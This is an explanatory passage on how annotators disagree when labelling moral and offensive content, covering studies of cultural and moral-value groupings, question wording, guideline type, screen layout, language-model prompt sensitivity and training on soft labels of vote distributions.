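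Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, collected data that allow such a comparison, although their annotators judged the offensiveness of online comments rather than conduct. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale and then answered a questionnaire about moral values such as care, equality, loyalty and purity. The researchers used these answers to group people with similar values into six clusters.

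For each region and each cluster, the study divided the agreement among members by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than with outsiders.

| Group | Ratio of inside to outside agreement |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.36 |
| North America | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 1.22 |
| Arab Culture | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 1.15 |
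| Indian Cultural Sphere | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 1.00 |
| Moral cluster with low concern for purity and moderate scores otherwise | 1.46 |
| Moral cluster that agreed least with the questionnaire | 0.75 |
| The other four moral clusters | 0.97 to 1.05 |

Most regions were more cohesive than chance would predict, but only one of the six moral clusters was. Davani and colleagues conclude that individual moral values shape perceptions of offensiveness. The first moral cluster in the table supports that, but the others give it little support. Members of the cluster that agreed least with the questionnaire agreed less with one another than with outsiders, so being unenthusiastic about these values doesn't seem to give people a common outlook.

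Agreement was also very low within every group, with coefficients from 0.07 to 0.18, where 0 is chance. Low values were to be expected, because the researchers had chosen half of the comments as ones earlier annotators were likely to have disagreed about. Still, knowing someone's region or moral cluster would help very little in predicting their answer. Inattention alone is unlikely to explain the rest of the disagreement, because everyone in the final data had passed five control questions. Much of it probably comes from individual differences that these groupings don't capture.

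A difference between regions can also come from language. *D3CODE* let people answer "I do not understand this message", and the average rate of that answer ranged from 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa to 6% in North America, Oceania and Western Europe. Surprisingly, the regions with the most native English speakers reported the most confusion, perhaps because people there were more willing to admit it and people elsewhere guessed. Davani and colleagues say that their data can't reliably separate a reader's limitations from an unclear text. This makes moral values a better trait to check than nationality, because there is less reason to expect people who care about purity to misread English idioms.

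A dataset maker can also look for individual annotators whom the majority label represents poorly. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) uses Cohen's kappa to measure how well each annotator's labels agreed with the majority labels on the same items. When annotators marked whether a text expressed disgust, a question about emotion rather than morality, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82. On a task about whether texts were positive or negative, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481.

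These figures are striking because each annotator's own label counted toward the majority. The emotion dataset averages fewer than four annotations per item, so each annotator had a substantial share of the vote. But Prabhakaran and colleagues note that some of these annotators may have misunderstood the task or labelled carelessly. On the positive-or-negative task, they found an average kappa of 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The difference was statistically significant but small next to the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). They found no significant differences by gender or political affiliation.

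People who judge acts by their consequences may turn up in every group, so finding no difference between groups wouldn't show that the dissenters were careless. The consistency of such people's own answers is better evidence. Someone who excuses the cancelled promise because the friend had plenty of help should also excuse other broken promises that did no harm.

### Rereading and discussion

The most direct test for a label error is to show annotators the item again with their answer and ask whether they still agree with it.

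Boerstler and colleagues included a small version of this in their larger study. After each choice, a window showed which patient would get the kidney, and people had to confirm the choice or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the contested pairs. This is good evidence that few people had clicked on the wrong patient. It is weaker evidence that few had misread the details, because people could confirm their choice without looking at the details again. For the promise, a better check would be to have dissenters reread the scenario and say who had cancelled and why.

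Discussion can uncover misreadings that a lone annotator would miss. When one annotator mentions that the friend had to carry everything alone, another may realise they overlooked that sentence and correct their label. But people in a discussion also persuade one another, and some give way to avoid an argument. If an annotator changes their label because someone convinced them that promises matter more than concerts, the first label wasn't an error, because it accurately recorded what they thought at the time.

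*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) shows how hard it would be to use discussion as a test of error. People judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. Some then discussed each dilemma with a language model that the researchers had programmed with a moral outlook, and judged it again. Later, everyone returned to judge the dilemmas alone. This last round can show whether a change outlasts the conversation. But a lasting change after talking to a model programmed with a moral outlook is at least as likely to come from persuasion as from the correction of an error.

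Evidence of this kind seems scarce for annotators of moral datasets. Dataset makers who use discussion should keep the answers from before and after it, and ask everyone who switches why.

### What an audit removed from a collection of moral tweets

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus shows what can happen when researchers look for errors without these checks. Ren and colleagues used this collection of about 35,000 tweets, which 23 annotators labelled. The tweets cover seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy.

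The annotators had training in moral foundations theory, which groups moral concerns into five pairs of virtues and vices: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. For each tweet, they selected every concern they thought it expressed, or marked it as non-moral, without judging anyone's conduct.

Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, measured agreement on each tweet by the entropy of its labels:

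entropy = −Σ p log p

Here *p* is one label's share of all the labels that annotators gave the tweet, and the sum runs over the labels. Entropy is zero if everyone chose the same single label, and it rises as the choices spread out. Agreement varied a lot by category. Many of the non-moral tweets had an entropy of zero, but few of the tweets about purity or degradation did.

Annotators disagreed for different reasons on three of the researchers' examples of high-entropy tweets. One tweet describes the death of Freddie Gray, an unarmed man, after police beat him. Harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral each received two votes, and authority and subversion received one each. With the natural logarithm, the entropy is 1.75, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six labels. The researchers explain that this tweet expresses several moral concerns. Another tweet says "no justice, no peace", and some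 annotators labelled it as degradation or non-moral, labels the researchers consider unrelated to the text. The last celebrates the arrest of the officers, and the researchers say that its labels depend on whether an annotator supports the police.

So a high entropy score can mean a text with several themes, a probable mistake or a political disagreement. Entropy can be high when nobody disagrees. If all four annotators select both harm and cheating, each label has a share of one half, the same as if two annotators had selected only harm and the other two only cheating.

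Mokhberian and colleagues removed the tweets with the highest entropy and trained RoBERTa to predict the majority label of the rest. Its accuracy and average F1 score rose as they removed more. Removing the same number of tweets at random did not help, so the smaller dataset can't explain the gain. The same filter gave only a small improvement on Reddit comments and none on news articles. In the news collection, annotators had highlighted passages about one assigned moral concern, and many passages had a highlight from only one person, so their entropy was zero.

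The gain on the tweets does not show that the removed labels were mistakes. The researchers filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the difficult tweets disappeared from the test set too. As the earlier example of the four-in-five threshold showed, an easier test raises a model's score even if the model has learned nothing new and no mistakes have been found.

Contested tweets are also hard to predict for reasons other than annotator error. When two labels tied, the researchers picked one at random, and no model can predict a random choice from the text. With so few annotators per tweet, a close vote is nearly as arbitrary. Removing these cases from the training data could help a model even on an unchanged test set, because their labels follow no pattern it can learn.

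As further evidence, Mokhberian and colleagues report that the model gave higher probabilities to the recorded labels after filtering. Earlier research had found that low probabilities often indicate mislabelled items. But a model should also give the recorded label a low probability when annotators are evenly split, so this test can't distinguish errors from contested items either.

Their second filter removes individual labels instead of whole tweets. It represents each text as a point, with texts of similar meaning close together, and discards a label if the text is far from others with that label and close to texts with a different one. This improved scores on all three collections. The filter is better suited to finding slips such as the label "degradation" for "no justice, no peace", because it uses the text and can keep the other annotators' labels. But it compares each label with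 those that most people gave to similar texts, so an annotator who consistently sees protest as loyalty where the others see subversion would lose many labels. The researchers recognise a version of this danger and suggest adjusting the removals so that they don't fall mainly on particular groups.

To find out whether the removed labels were errors, somebody would have to show the tweets to the annotators again and see whether most of them withdrew their labels. If most annotators stood by their labels, the audit would have removed real differences in how people read moral language.

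### Matching the treatment to the cause

Each of these checks leaves some explanations open, so a dataset maker needs to combine them. For the promise example, it makes sense to start with the easiest checks, asking the dissenters to confirm their answers and say who cancelled on whom. The dataset maker can then ask those who pass what they assumed about the friend's other help and how they understood "wrong", since wording can change moral answers. Only disagreement that remains after these questions is good evidence that people weigh promises and family differently. Disagreement on one item can have several causes, so the right treatment may differ between its annotators.

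The table adds one cause that the repeated-judgment studies suggest is common, which is that the annotator is undecided.

| Cause of a "not wrong" vote on the promise | Test | Fitting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: the annotator clicked the wrong button | Show the answer again and ask for confirmation | Correct the answer, or drop it if the annotator is unavailable |
| Unclear text: the annotator thought the friend had cancelled | Ask who did what | Rewrite the scenario and collect new answers from everyone |
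| Missing facts: the annotator assumed that the friend had other help | Ask what the annotator assumed, then supply the fact and see whether the answer changes | Make a separate item for each version, or allow the answer "it depends" |
| Different reading of the question: the annotator took "wrong" to mean "seriously wrong" | Ask for a paraphrase of the question, or ask about each meaning separately | Define the term and ask again, or record an answer for each meaning |
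| Undecided annotator: the reasons seem evenly balanced | Repeat the item weeks later, or offer a scale | Record the uncertainty, and don't count one answer as a firm view |
| Different moral weights: the annotator thinks that family comes first | Check that the answer survives the tests above and fits the same person's answers to similar items | Keep the answer as label variation, in a soft label or in annotator-level data |

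## Experiments on question wording and answer format

Someone who thinks it was slightly wrong to cancel on a friend, but not worth holding against the person who did it, could answer yes to "was it wrong?" and no to "is this person to blame?". The votes in a dataset therefore depend partly on which question its maker asked. Experiments can measure this effect by randomly assigning people to different questions about the same scenario.

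Survey researchers have found effects like this for decades. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. The two questions get different answers, even though forbidding something means not allowing it. They add that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts, which is a problem for moral datasets.

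### "Wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy"

In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had 740 people in the United States judge 15 short stories, including three trolley problems, a lie, a drunk driver and a man eating messily. People rated statements such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Each person saw the same adjective, randomly chosen from four, for all 15 stories. Higher averages mean harsher judgments.

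| Adjective | All 15 stories | Victimless taboos, such as consensual incest | Messy eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5.81 | 6.17 | 4.00 |
| Inappropriate | 5.80 | 6.31 | 4.10 |
| Forbidden | 5.59 | 6.17 | 3.41 |
| Blameworthy | 5.45 | 5.60 | 3.42 |

These differences are small. The effect size for the adjective was 0.019, so the adjective accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in ratings. It made no detectable difference to ratings of the stories about deceit, drunk driving, or stealing from a lost wallet. O'Hara and colleagues conclude that psychologists can legitimately compare studies that used different words.

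That seems right for averages on a nine-point scale, but wording matters more in a dataset with yes-or-no labels. Individual ratings of a story typically had a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the gap between "wrong" and "blameworthy" is about 0.15 standard deviations. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a shift of that size changes the answers of about 6% of people when opinion is evenly divided. An act that 53% of people call wrong might then be one that only 47% call blameworthy. A panel of five would have a majority for "wrong" 56% of the time and, if asked about blame instead, a majority for "blameworthy" 44% of the time. With 1,000 annotators the two labels would nearly always differ, because a larger panel reduces random noise but not the effect of the wording. If 90% of people called an act wrong, about 87% would call it blameworthy, so the wording would not change its label.

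O'Hara and colleagues point out that the average ratings for the taboos and for messy eating stayed on the same side of the midpoint whichever word people saw. Wording seemed to change how strongly people condemned an act, but not whether they condemned it. This holds for the groups of stories but not for every story in them. When the conditions in their results are averaged, the cannibalism story scores about 5.6 for "wrong" and 4.9 for "blameworthy", on opposite sides of the midpoint of 5. This is one comparison picked from many, so the difference could be chance, but one would expect labels to flip on stories like this, with ratings near the midpoint.

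Half of the participants also saw the word "morally" before the adjective. The word made them more lenient about messy eating, with ratings averaging 3.37 compared with 4.09 without it. Some people presumably read plain "wrong" as covering bad manners. An annotator who thinks cancelling on the friend was only rude might make the same distinction.

The size of the effect can also depend on the kind of act people judge. O'Hara and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the psychologist Cushman, in which people judged harmless acts more wrong than blameworthy only when the agent intended to cause harm and believed the act would do so. The choice between "wrong" and "blameworthy" would therefore affect the labels more in a dataset with many failed attempts to hurt somebody than in a dataset of broken promises.

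Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, questioned whether moral terms such as "wrong" and "impermissible" are interchangeable. They gave 660 people dilemmas in which a small transgression would prevent a larger harm. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether the transgression was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible and unacceptable, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action. Each dilemma came in three versions, which either said the act was legal, said it carried four years in prison, or didn't mention the law.

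People judged more harshly when asked the "should" and "best action" questions than when asked any of the others. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these questions draw attention to the cold calculation behind the act, and that people condemn it to protect their own reputation. A simpler explanation is that someone who thinks the choice is up to the agent can deny both that the agent *should* do it and that it would be wrong. If researchers count the first answer as condemnation, answers to the "should" question will look harsher even though nobody has changed their mind. A dataset that turned "no, you shouldn't" into the label "wrong" would have the same problem.

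The act's legality affected answers to all six questions. Average condemnation was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the dilemma did not specify, and 4.37 when the act was a crime. The effect was largest for "impermissible" (0.031, compared with 0.015 to 0.018 for the others), perhaps because people partly take "permissible" to mean "allowed by law". This difference between the words disappeared in a second analysis that grouped the ratings by dilemma, so it is tentative.

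Both designs have a weakness. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal gave each person six terms, which may encourage people to look for distinctions they wouldn't otherwise draw. O'Hara and colleagues gave each person only one adjective, so they could compare only group averages. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that the second kind of design alone cannot give an accurate estimate of how much framing changes moral judgments. If a new wording moved a fifth of people from "wrong" to "not wrong" and another fifth the other way, the averages would match even though two in five people had changed their answer.

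### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

Dataset makers can also tell annotators what standard to use, whereas changing an adjective leaves them free to use their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive guidelines, which ask for the annotator's own view, from prescriptive guidelines, which ask the annotator to apply a stated rule. To compare the two, they had 60 annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

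| Group | Question | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none beyond the question | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | same as the prescriptive group | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had an official-sounding question and a definition, yet its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal opinion, and they disagreed about largely the same posts. The high agreement in the prescriptive group therefore came from the detailed guidelines. Researchers who build a moral dataset by asking "is this action morally wrong?" and adding a one-sentence definition are probably collecting opinions, even if they intend otherwise.

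Based on the published figures, the less common answer, presumably "hateful", made up about 20% of answers in the descriptive and control groups and 17% in the prescriptive group. So the guidelines hardly changed how many posts people marked, but they made people agree more on which ones.

Agreement of this kind can reflect the guidelines rather than the annotators' own moral views. Suppose the guidelines for a moral dataset say that breaking a promise is wrong unless someone's health is at stake. All five annotators would label the cancelled promise "wrong", including the two who think that family comes first, and kappa would be very high. But the dataset maker wrote that answer into the instructions, and the annotators only confirmed that a concert isn't a medical emergency. They could agree just as closely when applying a rule that none of them believed.

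Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general. Prescriptive guidelines suit a company that needs a model to apply its content policy, and they put the standard in writing, where others can object to it. Descriptive guidelines suit someone who wants to know what people think, although representing a population well takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets whose makers choose neither, because the labels then mix the annotators' opinions with the makers' rule in unknown proportions.

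The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines also changes what a three-to-two vote means. Under prescriptive guidelines, either an annotator misapplied a rule or the rule has a gap, and the dataset's maker can fix either. The same vote may be a good result under descriptive guidelines.

### Whether a feature is present and whether a rule is broken

One way to try to avoid moral disagreement is to ask annotators only about facts. For example, they could say whether the narrator broke a promise, and a computer could then apply the rule that breaking promises is wrong. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same labels as asking people directly if someone broke the rule.

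They invented four codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of crowdworkers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker answered yes to any of the three. Another group read the code, said whether the photo or comment violated it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 photos or comments, with 20 workers per item in each group. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the first set of labels "descriptive". Röttger and colleagues use that word for personal opinions, so "feature labels" and "violation labels" are clearer here.)

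The feature labels produced more violations than the other set under all four codes. The two sets would have matched if people judged rules by checking the facts and applying the logic. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of meals. Among meals whose feature labels were divided, it was significant for up to 63%.

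With an 18-point gap, if 60% of people call a dog too big, only 42% judge that it breaks the rule, so the majority label reverses.

The researchers tested whether the group that saw the code answered differently only because it knew more about the situation. They told a third group about the setting, for example that the meals should be healthy, and asked it only about features. Its answers still differed from the violation labels, and for meals and dogs they did not differ significantly from the first group's. Asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the violation.

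Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when an answer amounts to an accusation. Calling a borderline dog large wouldn't hurt its owner, but saying that it breaks the building's rules could. This explanation fits the results well, but some of the gap could also arise because the feature labels count a yes to any of three questions as a violation. Someone who wrongly answers yes to each question 5% of the time will produce a false violation about 14% of the time.

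The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on violation labels from new items. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The loss in accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20 to 40% label noise or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. These models were small by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones, but a larger model trained on feature labels would still learn to predict judgments about features rather than judgments about violations.

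This loss is an error only if the violation labels are the right target. They are if the aim is to predict how people would enforce a rule. But if the workers who gave the benefit of the doubt were just being timid, the feature labels might be closer to what the rule requires.

In the cancelled promise example, all five annotators might say that the narrator broke a promise, four that this violated the rule "keep your promises", and three that it was wrong. A dataset could record any of these counts as a moral judgment. Moral Stories labels an action bad because its writer made it break a rule, which corresponds roughly to the second count. The Norm Bank merges those labels with answers about whether an action was wrong.

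### Screen layout and the order of items

Answers can change even when the question and the rule stay the same. Kern and colleagues had 917 annotators label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, and gave everyone the same definitions and examples. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five screen layouts and collected three annotations of every tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Annotations marking hate speech | Annotations marking offensive language |
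|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout, produced the fewest positive answers to both questions. It takes the fewest clicks, and an annotator in a hurry can tick one box and move on. In the layouts with two rounds, each question got more positive answers when it came in the first round, and annotators may have been tired by the second. The same group had found a larger effect in an earlier study, where annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

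Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels from different layouts and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. These low values partly reflect differences between annotators, because two panels of three people would often disagree even if they used the same screen. The clearer evidence for an effect of layout is that the single-screen labels for offensive language agreed less with the labels from other layouts (0.63 to 0.66) than those labels agreed with one another (0.70 to 0.74).

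The layout had a modest effect on trained models. Kern and colleagues trained a BERT model on the labels from each of the five layouts and tested each model on annotations from all five. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative cases) was 77.2% for the single-screen model and 79.2 to 80.2% for the rest. Models did no better when the test labels came from the same layout as their training labels. But the single-screen model's predictions also differed from those of the other four, so the layout had some influence on what the models learned.

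Earlier items can also influence answers to later ones. O'Hara and colleagues always put the "loop" case, a variant of diverting the train, in the middle of their three trolley stories. Half of the participants read it right after the plain diversion, and half right after the push from the footbridge. Averaged over the adjectives, condemnation of the loop case was about 3.0 after the diversion and 4.9 after the push. This difference is five times the gap between "wrong" and "blameworthy". The effect size for order across the three trolley stories was 0.079, compared with 0.019 for the adjective across all 15 stories.

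An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described a similar experience. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator became more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores. The paper also cites work on order effects in other annotation tasks, including Beck and colleagues (2024) on hate speech and offensive language. Each Estonian annotator saw the texts in a different random order. This is good practice because it stops any one text from always following the same neighbour, but it lowers agreement, whereas a fixed order could raise kappa by giving every annotator the same bias.

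An exercise done before rating can change the labels. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators who first did an exercise designed to draw on their lived experience rated items as more harmful than a control group did, with an average of 3.12 compared with 2.78. The entropy of their labels was also higher, at 2.05 bits compared with 1.88, which suggests more varied answers. Part of that difference may be due to sample size, since the control group gave about 15 ratings per item and the other group 20, and entropy tends to come out lower in smaller samples.

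### How ten ratings become three different labels

So far the format has changed people's answers. It can also change the label when everyone's opinion stays exactly the same.

Suppose ten annotators rate the cancelled promise on a five-point scale, where 1 means clearly fine, 2 mostly fine, 3 neither, 4 somewhat wrong and 5 clearly wrong. Their ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Four people are on the "wrong" side, three on the "fine" side and three in the middle. To publish a label, the dataset maker has to choose a cut-off and decide what to do with the threes.

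| Rule | Votes for "wrong" | Votes for "not wrong" | Majority label | Label if four in five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and above is wrong, and a 3 is not | 4 | 6 | not wrong | discard |
| 3 and above is wrong | 7 | 3 | wrong | discard |
| Drop the threes | 4 | 3 | wrong | discard |
| Keep the threes as a third answer, and require more than half of all ten | 4 | 3 | discard | discard |
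| Only a 5 is wrong | 1 | 9 | not wrong | not wrong |

All five rules are defensible, and a paper might describe any of them in half a sentence. Under the last rule, which works like the "clearly wrong" instruction in ETHICS, this divided item reaches 90% agreement and passes the threshold.

Soft labels have the same problem. Among people who gave a verdict, the share for "wrong" ranges from 0.1 under the last rule to 0.7 under the second.

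A forced yes-or-no question hides these choices by leaving them to the annotators. The person who answered 4 and the person who answered 5 cast identical votes. The three in the middle have to pick a side, and their votes decide the result. If they all give the narrator the benefit of the doubt, the vote is six to four for "not wrong". If they each toss a coin, "wrong" wins half the time, "not wrong" wins one time in eight, and the rest are ties. The published file would show a split vote but not that three of the voters had no view.

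Adding an "it depends" option lets the three undecided annotators say so, but people with weak opinions on either side also choose it. If those three and two of the annotators who answered 4 choose it, the count becomes two for "wrong", three for "not wrong" and five for "it depends". The lead between the two verdicts switches from "wrong" to "not wrong" because the people who condemned the act felt less strongly than those who excused it. If everyone except the two extreme raters chose "it depends", the verdicts would be tied at one each. Scoring a model that answers "it depends" is a separate problem.

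Averaging the ratings would use the strength of people's opinions, but an average measures something different from a share of votes, and the two can rank acts differently. Suppose all ten annotators rate a white lie 4, while nine rate an insult 5 and one rates it 1. The insult has the higher average (4.6 to 4.0), but the white lie has the higher share of "wrong" votes (100% to 90%). *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes how Google's Perspective API, a tool for scoring online comments, gives a text a training label of 0.3 for toxicity if three of ten annotators find it toxic. Readers could easily take 0.3 to mean "mildly toxic", but the three annotators may have found the text vile.

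### Whether language models are affected in the same way

Researchers often ask language models moral questions in the same formats they use with people. Models are sensitive to some changes that people would hardly notice.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of how language models answer Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. The original prompts called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg changed these labels to "(A)" and "(B)", swapped the order of the outcomes, or altered the punctuation, and counted how often the model chose a different outcome.

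| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" in place of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 20% |
| Outcomes in the opposite order | 52% | 19% |
| A question mark at the end of the instruction | 69% | 11% |

The larger and newer model was much steadier. Some of the changes may also be random, because the models ran at a setting where they can give different answers to the same prompt. Even so, one answer in five is a lot to change in response to a new pair of labels.

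Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in the original set of dilemmas. When the groups differed in size, Case 1 spared more people about 75% of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to favor saving more lives. After they balanced the dilemmas, one model chose Case 2 in 99% of them, and several moral preferences reported in the earlier study disappeared or changed. They report that models were highly accurate in every format when a case involved no real dilemma. People's judgments are also most sensitive to wording in close cases.

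Li (2025), in *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation*, describes the same sensitivity to the order of answer options in a task that isn't about morality, where language models classify biomedical texts.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied whether models favour "yes" or "no" as an answer. In their first experiment, which used 22 dilemmas, models preferred inaction more strongly than a representative sample of 285 Americans did. But if the question is always "should I do it?", a preference for inaction and a preference for saying "no" produce the same answer. To separate them, a researcher has to ask about the same choice in both directions. A model that favours "no" would say "no" to both "should I cancel on my friend?" and "should I still help my friend?", advising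 the narrator to help with the move in the first case and to cancel in the second.

In their second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found this pattern in every model they tested except GPT-4o, but not in the human participants. The models also showed the bias toward inaction again.

A tendency to say "no" can distort benchmark scores. Suppose a model cannot judge contested items and answers "no" 70% of the time regardless of content. It will score about 70% on items with the gold label "no" and 30% on items with the gold label "yes". If most items are labeled "no", the score will overstate the model's moral judgment, and reversing the questions so that most labels become "yes" will lower it. Testers can ask each question in both directions, such as "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this unacceptable?", and check that the two answers are consistent.

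Giving people and models identical questions doesn't solve this. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Sonnet the exact wording, options and rating scales from earlier human studies. That is the natural way to compare them, but models may favour an option for its position or label, so the researchers ran supplementary checks. When a model refused to answer, they sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose one of the options. This turned the original question into a forced choice, which is closer to pressing a reluctant annotator than to asking an ordinary one.

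Some biases persist across answer formats. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models judged people's competence from their faces, both when choosing between two faces and when using a nine-point scale. According to *A moral Turing test*, models can also react to the framing of a scenario much as people do, though GPT-3.5 perhaps did so more strongly. Most of the models in these experiments are from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may answer more consistently, as Llama 3.1 did compared with Llama 2, but this has to be tested with reworded questions because a high score on one wording doesn't show consistency.

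### Combining answers to different questions

Kern and colleagues describe two ways to interpret the differences in labels between their layouts. If each tweet has one true label, the layouts add noise. If the labels from each layout are equally valid, changing the layout changes what the model is supposed to learn. The second interpretation is usually better for moral questions. A careful person can correctly give different answers to "Was it wrong?", "Is anyone to blame?" and "Did this break the rule?" about the same case, so labels gathered with different questions measure different things.

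A dataset maker who wants to merge such labels can test how well they correspond by taking a few hundred shared items and randomly assigning half the annotators to each question. If "blameworthy" gets 5 percentage points fewer votes than "wrong" on every item, a different cut-off will roughly align the labels. If the gap is zero for most items and 40 points for a few, no single adjustment will work. Such uneven gaps are likely when one dataset asks what people should do and the other asks what is wrong. For example, many people would say that you don't have to lend a neighbour your ladder, but hardly any of them would say that lending it is wrong.

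The comparison is only possible if the original dataset includes its exact question, instructions, answer options and cut-off. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend publishing the labeling prompts and stating which uses the labels are suitable for. A moral dataset should at least store the question beside each label, so that "wrong: 0.6" becomes "60% of annotators answered yes to 'was cancelling morally wrong?', with no middle option".

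## Training on the whole distribution of votes

A model can also be trained on the split in annotators' votes, such as "60% answered yes." It then learns to predict that 60% of people would call the cancelled promise wrong, rather than simply labeling it wrong. Forum threads are a convenient source of such data because the commenters have already voted.

### Five verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) introduces a dataset of this kind built from r/AmITheAsshole, the forum that also supplied the long scenarios in ETHICS. It has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgments, each taken from a comment replying directly to the post. The average is 19 judgments per anecdote but the median is eight, because a few posts attracted far more comments than the rest.

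ETHICS kept only posts with 95% agreement, whereas Scruples also kept divisive ones. In one of these, the narrator asks whether it was wrong to keep quiet about a friend cheating on his wife. Seven commenters blamed the narrator and eight didn't, so a single comment decided the majority label.

Commenters on the forum can choose from five verdicts. The shares below come from the development set, the 2,500 anecdotes set aside for tuning models.

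| Verdict | Share of judgments |
|---|---|
| The author is in the wrong | 29.8% |
| The other person is in the wrong | 54.4% |
| Everybody is in the wrong | 4.8% |
| Nobody is in the wrong | 8.9% |
| More information needed | 2.1% |

The last three verdicts make up about 16% of judgments, and a dataset that allows only "wrong" and "not wrong" cannot record them. A commenter on the promise might think nobody was in the wrong, since the narrator had a good excuse and the friend had a right to be annoyed. Another might want to know who else was helping with the move.

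Majority vote makes the rarer verdicts rarer still. One of the baselines in the paper ignores the text and, it seems, always answers "other". Its score implies that "other" is the top verdict on about 69% of the development anecdotes, although it makes up only 54% of the judgments. (Part of the gap could arise because popular posts contribute more judgments.)

The counts are approximate because a program extracted the verdicts by searching comments for the forum's abbreviations. In a hand check of 625 comments, the program caught 94% of the "other" verdicts but only 78% of the requests for more information.

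The second part of Scruples has 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from the anecdotes. For each pair, at least five crowdworkers said which action was less ethical. Jiang and colleagues added these comparisons to Delphi's training data. Lourie and colleagues vetted the workers with MACE, the model that treats anyone who departs from the inferred truth as not trying. That probably removed careless workers, but may also have removed some with unusual moral views, which would make the recorded distributions narrower than the real ones.

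### Cross-entropy against a soft label

To train on a soft label, developers can keep the loss function they would normally use, called cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ sⱼ log pⱼ

Here *sⱼ* is the share of annotators who gave verdict *j*, *pⱼ* is the probability the model assigns to it, and the sum runs over the verdicts. With a majority label, one share is 1 and the others are 0. The table compares the two targets for the promise, where three of five annotators said "wrong".

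| Model's probability of "wrong" | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model's prediction approaches certainty. The soft label gives the lowest loss at a prediction of 0.6 and penalises certainty heavily. That lowest loss is 0.67, the entropy of the votes.

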